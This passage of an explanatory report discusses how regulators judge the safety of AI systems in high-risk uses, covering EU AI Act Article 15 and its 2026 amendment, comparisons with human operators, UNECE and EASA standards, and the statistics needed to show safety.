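The EU AI Act will be binding, but it is less specific. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, for example through backup plans. The article sets no numerical threshold for "appropriate" and doesn't require an operational design domain.

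An amendment that came into force in July 2026 also gave companies more time to meet the law's requirements for high-risk systems. The requirements now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in education or employment, and from August 2, 2028 to systems built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

### Comparing a model with the alternatives

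One objection to these demands is that people and physics-based models also fail in new conditions. A pilot may never have practised for a particular combination of faults. The National Academies note that human controllers can lose track of a situation, miss signs of danger and take the wrong action. Conventional models also make errors, such as the physics-based weather ensemble's many false alarms about extreme heat.

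An imperfect model should be compared with the best available alternative in the same conditions, because refusing to use it can lead to deaths. Suppose the system in the example, with up to 53 failures per million uses, would replace human operators who fail 100 times per million. Rejecting it because it fails 5% of the time in unfamiliar conditions would cause at least 47 additional failures per million uses.

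Regulators have partly accepted this argument. The draft UN rules required a driving system to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. This standard is higher than average human driving, which includes driving by people who are drunk or tired. In aviation, mefby reports that EASA's June proposal would lower the required level of assurance by one step for a system that clearly makes operations safer overall, except where a failure could be most catastrophic.

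It is harder to show that a new system improves safety when the existing one is already very safe. Commercial jets had a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights in 2022. At that rate, according to the National Academies, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. By the rule of three, showing from flights alone that a new system is at least this safe would take about 27 million flights without a fatal accident. Showing that self-driving cars match the death rate of US drivers would take about 250 million miles without a death, roughly twice Waymo's total by September 2025. Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so evidence about them accumulates faster.

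The best alternative may also be a combination in which the model handles familiar conditions and people handle the rest. If people fail in 2% of the unfamiliar cases, the example has at most 23 failures per million uses instead of 53. This assumes that the monitor recognises every unfamiliar case and that the person is ready to take over, and neither can be taken for granted. EASA warns that operators can trust a system too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Someone who has watched a system work correctly for months may be slower to respond than someone who was in control all along.

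Two options with the same failure rate can also differ in how easily engineers can correct them. If a physics-based model fails, engineers can check which equation or assumption no longer holds. A fleet running one model can repeat the same mistake, as the towed pickup showed, until the developer finds the cause and updates the software. A regulator might therefore reasonably demand a lower failure rate from such a fleet than from human drivers, or require the operator to start with a few vehicles and add more as evidence accumulates.
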